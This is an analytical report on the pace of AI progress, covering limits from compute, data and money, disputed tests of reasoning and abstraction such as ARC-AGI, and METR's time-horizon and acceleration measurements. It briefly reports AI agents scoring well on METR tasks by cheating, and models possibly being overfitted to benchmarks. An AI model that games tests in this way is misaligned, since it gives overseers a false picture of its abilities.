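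AI companies can probably outbid many other buyers, so scarce memory mainly raises their computing costs. But they couldn't keep doubling their memory purchases this way for long, because they would soon need most of the supply.

Developers also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* found that AI's electricity use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Demand for inference has since grown much faster than supply, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A company with paying customers waiting may prefer to delay a very large training run, even if it has the chips for one.

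### The stock of human text

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that developers will have trained on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 10^27 FLOP needs roughly 58 trillion tokens, which is comfortably within the stock. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs roughly 820 trillion, nearly three times the stock.

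Training on the same text four times brings roughly the benefit of four times as much text, according to research cited in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, although further repeats help less and less. Four passes would stretch 300 trillion tokens to the equivalent of about 1,200 trillion, enough for the larger run. But many developers train smaller models on much more text than Chinchilla's ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, the 2030 run would need about 2,600 trillion tokens, more than four passes could supply.

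Other kinds of data can fill part of the gap. In one experiment, adding computer code to the training data improved a model's handling of ordinary language about as much as doubling the language data. Models can also write training text. This synthetic data can supply examples that are rare in human writing, but it may pass on a model's faults and may not improve abilities as much as real data.

Patel and Han regard the value of synthetic data as a crucial open question. Most of the text collections they compared were different selections from the same web archive, and more careful selection can only improve training data so far. If synthetic data added little, the main source of progress in pretraining would stall. They have no particular reason to expect this, and the sharp fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses during 2026 suggests that it has not happened to the leading developers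 yet.

For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks and ways to score them more than they need text. There is no fixed stock of these to count, and their supply depends on money and people's time. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including such tasks. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not prevent it.

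### Money and the first limit to bind

Companies were on course to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI notes that this spending takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies behind it. Some, such as Meta and Oracle, have also issued large amounts of bonds. Part of the funding is circular, because chip makers such as Nvidia invest in AI companies that buy their chips. This makes it harder to tell who would lose money if AI companies disappointed their investors.

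Spending can't keep rising at this rate for many more years unless AI starts to transform the economy. AI chips deliver about 49% more computing per dollar each year, far too little to sustain fourfold yearly growth in computing. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, spending on new capacity would have to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled each year, it would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output.

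AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough that investors keep funding them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

The length of training runs will probably be the first limit reached, around 2027, but it would only slow growth. Money is the first limit that could end fourfold growth, most likely between 2028 and 2030. Training text can last until then if developers repeat and supplement it, and companies have so far found ways to build large sites quickly. Shortages of memory, chips and electricity matter mostly because they raise the price of each further increase. If AI earns enough to pay those prices, manufacturing and electricity become the main limits instead, since a chip factory can't be finished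 in a few months at any price.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that all the main inputs can keep growing until the end of the decade. It lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. A change in sentiment would be the most sudden, because investors could stop funding new data centres within months, even if every model so far had followed its scaling law.

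AI progress would continue even if spending stopped growing rapidly. A company that buys the same number of chips every year still adds to its stock until the old ones wear out, and each year's chips are better. It could also keep improving its methods.

### What slower compute growth would do to methods

If methods improved independently of compute, slower growth in compute would slow progress only fairly mildly. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year, and a 100-fold increase takes about 1.7 years. If growth in compute fell to twofold and efficiency kept its pace, the same increase would take about 2.6 years.

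But if most past gains came from ideas that help most at large scale, slower scaling would also slow the gains from methods. If efficiency then rose only 1.6-fold a year, close to what Patel and Han measured in small models, the 100-fold increase would take about four years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is AI's ability, A is the quality of the available methods, and T is the training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A leaves C at 100 because there is too little compute to use the better methods, while doubling T raises C to 400. In reality, better methods would probably help somewhat even without extra compute, but the formula shows how a breakthrough could have little effect until larger training runs became affordable.

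Slower scaling could also make breakthroughs harder to find, since some show their value only in large training runs. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that helps at large scale could even look harmful in a small test. Researchers also need large runs to rule out bad ideas. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

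*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out a more hopeful explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their employers were scaling. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, and might find them. Better training text and better reinforcement learning tasks seem the most promising places to look, since their value may not depend on ever larger runs.

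Recent progress gives this some support. Anthropic's models improved rapidly in 2026, mostly without record-sized training runs, but the company's total compute grew quickly throughout. No leading developer has yet had to keep improving its models on a fixed supply of chips.

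## Tests of abilities that current methods are said to lack

If there are abilities that current methods can't learn, more chips, text and money will bring only limited progress. Sceptics have suggested many such abilities, and researchers have built tests for several of them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the standard warning against such lists in 2019. *The Bitter Lesson* describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but each time, general methods that used growing computing power to search through possibilities or learn from data eventually did much better. Anyone who says that networks need a special component for common sense or causality is therefore recommending a kind of approach that has usually done worse than general methods. But the essay doesn't imply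 that the methods developers are now scaling are the right ones, and Sutton has since become a critic of language models.

### Reasoning that survives changed wording

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks generalise well to examples that resemble their training data but poorly to others. A person who learns to add can add any two numbers, because the rule has variables, as algebra does. In Marcus's view, a network only approximates the rule from examples, so more examples widen the range of cases where the approximation works but don't produce the rule. He advocates hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs.

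If Marcus is right, a model should do worse when a familiar problem is changed in ways that don't affect how to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study done at Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested this on 25 models. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and generated 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

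Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models math problems with clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%, and first showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem often didn't help. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

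Part of this result has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Changing the names and numbers made a significant difference to only 8 models, and half of those cases were explained by the new versions containing larger numbers than the originals. The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones.

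Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant clauses, which had lowered scores the most. In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* used the same 100 problems and changed them in seven ways, at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material.

Agents have to ignore much messier distractions than those in school mathematics problems, which are now an easy case. *AgentNoiseBench* (February 2026) tested agents that received faulty or irrelevant information from users and tools. Reasoning models were less robust than ordinary ones in most settings, and tended to invent explanations that made the noise seem sensible. This fault resembles the one in the kiwi problem, although the strongest current models came out after the test.

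### Long chains of reasoning

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well up to a certain size, after which their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, though their length limits allowed more. Giving them the algorithm barely helped.

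Critics quickly found problems with the method. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move, so the solution to a large puzzle could be too long for them to output. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, models wrote one that worked for 15 discs.

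*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) partly supported both sides. Models easily solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even though the 255 moves required should fit comfortably into an answer.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that errors accumulate as a model generates text, which would explain this. If a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token, its chance of giving a faultless answer is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. Reasoning training makes both assumptions less realistic, because models learn to check their work.

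Developers can also limit errors from outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. They called the model several times for each move, and a program made the move that won the vote. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Marcus can fairly reply that this was the kind of hybrid critics had recommended, because an ordinary program kept track of the discs and counted the votes. Even so, an AI system had overcome the collapse in less than six months.

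### Abstraction from a few examples

François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, thinks that most tests of AI measure skill when they should measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. More training could therefore keep improving a program's skill at a task such as chess without making the program more intelligent.

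A test of intelligence in this sense needs tasks that nobody could have practised. Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30, showing a pattern before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule behind the change, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and all the rules rely on ideas that small children have, such as objects, insides and outsides.

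The program that won the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), larger pretrained models still did poorly on the test for years afterward. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started a million-dollar competition, which ARC Prize (2024) described as an experiment to find out whether AGI needs new ideas. The record rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, largely through test-time training, in which a program uses a puzzle's examples to adjust a model's weights before the model answers. That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in its most expensive configuration, the result that surprised Bengio.

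ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles whose rules combine several steps. People need about five minutes for each one, ten times as long as for the originals. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%.

Both tests are now nearly solved. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Competition entries, which have to run offline on modest hardware, have almost caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and that three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the main prize.

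Chollet's critique was partly right. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that pretrained models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so larger pretraining runs alone were not enough. Models did well once they could reason during the test. But if reasoning training was a refinement, as most of the experiments on it suggest, then refinement was enough for this test.

The 2026 competition supports the same conclusion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard with an open Chinese model. Several agents write and test programs that might produce the right grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the permitted chips and trained it further on records of agents at work. The prize was meant to find a missing idea, but no single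 component accounts for the score.

The most serious objection to the high scores is that developers may have turned Chollet's test of intelligence back into a test of skill. They can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on millions of the results. The foundation found a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3. The prompt presented the puzzles as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning, using the test's colour code. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training.

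### World models and causal reasoning

LeCun doubts that a system can learn how the world works by predicting words. Text leaves out most of what everyone can see, and he often points out that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. Predicting every pixel of a video doesn't work well either, because the model wastes capacity on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

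LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns each piece of a video into a compact summary, and another predicts the summary of a hidden or future piece from the visible ones. Because training compares summaries instead of pixels, the model can ignore details such as leaves and keep the path of an approaching car. To plan, it predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build a company around this approach.

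Judea Pearl argues that observation alone can't separate causes from correlations. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but to learn that it doesn't cause the storm, someone has to intervene or already know something about how barometers work. Language models can partly get around this because the books they learn from describe many interventions that people have made. An agent can also run its own experiments.

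ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether AI can do that in an unfamiliar setting. It is a collection of small video games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid with a handful of possible actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. To avoid games that were too alike, the designers rejected a game if one program could play both it and another game and was less than half as long as two separate programs. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores very low.

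In the first months, AI was hopeless at it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. The scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
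| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard harness, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. The provider's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for those two features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored surprisingly low on the benchmark for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics.

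TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard result. This criticism of the headlines is fair, but the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months was measured under the same conditions.

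Models already had some of this ability in the summer. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to the weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%, compared with 13% in the standard harness. These scores are weaker evidence than scores on hidden games because developers can practise on the public ones, but practice can't explain the difference between harnesses.

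Astra did much of this without being made to. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote notes in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this respect even after AI learned to finish the games. (They are still far cheaper. The best run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.)

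A system that discovers rules by experiment, writes them down and uses them to predict what will happen surely has a world model. The sceptics' claim that language models can't build one is therefore false for small, orderly worlds. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and doesn't call Astra AGI. LeCun's argument was about the physical world, which is noisy and continuous, unlike the games' grids of 16 colours.

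### Continual learning

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models could become another case of the bitter lesson, as the losing approach. They use enormous computing power, but they learn human knowledge by imitating what people wrote. Unlike an animal, a model in pretraining has no goals, doesn't act and doesn't find out whether it was right. Its weights also stop changing once developers release it. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models.

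Developers can't simply leave training switched on. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so training on something new tends to damage what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also get worse at learning new things. For *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task. When they kept resetting a small number of little-used units, the network went on learning. This is a modest change to ordinary deep learning, so a refinement may be enough to fix this second problem, although nobody knows whether the method works as well in a large language model.

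For now, developers mostly rely on notes. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, each agent records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, which it can consult after its context window fills up and is reset. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's top paper prize for giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and letting it search that history with code.

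Notes are clearly enough for a game that lasts a few hours, but they may not be enough for a job, because much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into words. Someone who has read excellent notes on playing the violin still can't play it. An agent also has to search months of its own notes and find the relevant ones when it needs them. No test of this kind of learning is as well established as ARC-AGI, so it is hard to tell how quickly the gap is narrowing. Genewein and colleagues still counted the gap as open in autumn 2026.

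### Learning from little data

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deepest problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other does well after only 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, but with far more practice. This could explain why they do so well on tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, sometimes introduce a new one and then bring back the old one.

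Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was returning to research, now with much bigger computers. He thought that a hundred times more scale would improve models but not transform them.

A child hears or reads about 100 million words by the early teens, and the language models of 2023 were already training on roughly 30,000 times as much text. Defenders of current methods reply that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance, and that pretraining is the equivalent for a model. After pretraining, Astra learned its games with fewer actions than people needed. But counting actions is not enough under Chollet's definition, which also takes into account the experience a system had before the test.

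Training a network from scratch removes the advantage of pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer this way on about a thousand puzzles, in an hour and a half on one gaming chip. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, better than many large language models, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That score would have comfortably won the 2025 competition if the model had done as well on the hidden puzzles. These results suggest that deep learning can be far more efficient than pretraining implies, at least for puzzles that share a small set of basic ideas.

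Marcus's hybrids also do respectably with little data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples. The system solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger present their work as a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Since large models now score above 95%, the better argument for symbolic methods is that they are cheap and people can read their reasoning.

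### Physical skill

To fold a shirt, a robot needs to know how cloth moves and how hard to grip. It can't learn this from descriptions of folded shirts, and no collection of recordings of robots doing such tasks is comparable in size to the internet. People who think scaling will work here mostly hope to make up for the shortage with ordinary video, simulation and large fleets of robots.

Meta tested LeCun's version of this idea with V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues, 2025). The model trained on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, it could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them in the specified place 65% to 80% of the time. Around the same time, Physical Intelligence extended a language model to control robots, and its π0.5 system tidied kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, with frequent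 mistakes. Neither method came near a child's dexterity, though both results are well over a year old and robots can probably do better now.

Driving is the clearest example of a physical skill that AI has acquired. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities after many millions of miles of recorded and simulated practice, while a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so in his terms AI can now drive but is still less intelligent than the teenager.

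### Which gaps have closed

The latest results sort the gaps roughly as follows:

| Claimed gap | State in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning despite changed wording | Closed in school mathematics, narrowing for agents | Only one older model collapsed when distracted |
| Abstraction from few examples | Closed on grid puzzles | 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| World models and causal reasoning | Closed in small games, narrowing elsewhere | Up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, 81% in the standard harness |
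| Continual learning | Open | Notes work for hours, but weights stay fixed |
| Learning from little data | Open | Small models improving on puzzles, far behind people in general |
| Physical skill | Open | Basic handling of objects, driving after huge amounts of practice |

The results in the top half of the table contradict any claim that systems built on language models would never manage these tasks. But critics often made narrower claims. Chollet said that pretraining would not solve ARC-AGI-1, and it didn't. Marcus called for symbolic tools, and many of the best systems now write and run programs.

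Some critics object only to scaling a single model. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a team of specialised agents will always learn faster. In their analysis, a single model's error falls with the number of training examples N as N^(−1/D), where D measures the complexity of all its tasks together. A specialist's error falls as N^(−1/d), where d is the much smaller complexity of one task. With a million examples, N^(−1/D) is 0.50 if D is 20, and N^(−1/d) is 0.06 if d is 5. However, the proof assumes that something sends each task to the right specialist almost without error. It also assumes that a single network can't learn to divide up the work internally, though mixtures of experts already do something like that.

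The ARC Prize Foundation's remaining objection is harder to answer. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's models reason well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and training can give them exact feedback, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. The games are some evidence against this, because the player has to learn the rules from scratch. But the player is still told when a level is finished, and much of the work in science and business provides no such signal.

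If critics respond to each defeat only with a harder test, their claim that something is missing no longer predicts anything. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and ARC-AGI-3 took less than six months in the more generous harness. In their defence, Chollet's group wrote in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and they describe the gap they measure as a moving target. Their next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require AI to create new ideas.

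The remaining gaps are equally weak evidence that AI needs a breakthrough. For five years, deep learning seemed unable to pass ARC-AGI-1. In July 2026 it seemed unable to pass ARC-AGI-3 too, although a different harness would have greatly changed the scores. A gap can stay open because few people have worked on it, the data are expensive to collect, or the test gives a model no way to use what it has learned. Progress in physical skill may well be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of ideas.

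Continual learning is the best candidate for a missing breakthrough. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s, and developers have a strong commercial reason to fix it, yet they still release models whose weights don't change after release. However, companies could get most of the benefit from better notes and frequent retraining, in which case they might never learn whether the breakthrough was necessary.

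## The record of working systems

To measure how fast AI is improving as a whole, rather than in separate abilities, researchers need to place models from different years on one scale. The two most widely used scales are METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, and Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests.

### How METR measures a time horizon

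Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what a higher test score meant in practice. METR explained in its summary that agents at the time often had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together.

The current set has 228 tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and automatic scoring. One of the longer tasks, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Work that people could easily split into independent pieces doesn't count as a long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count only as one-hour tasks.

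METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for attempts that scored well by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time:

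p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

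A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

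### How fast time horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with more long tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every 89 days is a 17-fold increase each year.

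| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported 14.5 hours, then corrected a calculation error. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

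The OECD's Progress Continues scenario starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes on METR's older tasks and assumes it keeps doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would have reached 16 hours around March 2027, but it got there almost a year earlier. Part of that gap comes from the change of tasks, since GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes on the newer set. Starting from 214 minutes with the same doubling time, the scenario reaches 16 hours in November 2026, about half a year later than AI did.

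### How far to trust the horizons

The completion times for the longest tasks are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much such uncertainties matter. METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could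 change the slope.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that AI succeeds nearly as often on tasks that take people 30 minutes as on tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the growth since GPT-4 less impressive, but not the most recent growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose twelvefold in a year, entirely in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

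A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The people it times are new to each task, like freelancers, so an employee who knows the project could be much faster. Real work also involves other people and goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when reviewers judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects that horizons would differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

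### The capabilities index

Epoch AI's index treats a model's ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from the model's results on many tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index covering only mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and k sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If k is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one two units above it has an 88% chance. A program finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were given mostly different tests. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

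In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures: its main index, the mathematics index, METR's time horizons and a machine-learning test called WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted later results. Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models that started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

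WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in recent reinforcement learning. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. But the result is consistent with the suspicion that progress has been fastest where developers can easily train on automatic scores.

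### Anthropic's faster pace

In November 2026, news outlets reported that METR had found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. METR's central finding was about how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and AI's contribution to that pace was a separate, less certain estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), however, describes the finding as AI doubling the speed of the company's progress.

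EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, which covers tasks with checkable results. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

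Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. The difference matters because a single jump might not happen again. METR also warned that Anthropic's models may have become too closely fitted to the tests, and that the company's earlier progress had been comparatively slow, which makes its later pace look faster.

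### Four mathematical results

In May 2026, AI resolved a somewhat famous mathematical problem for the first time, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Six months later, it helped prove the most famous one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once between those two events. Four of the autumn's results are especially hard to reconcile with the view that current methods can't produce anything new.

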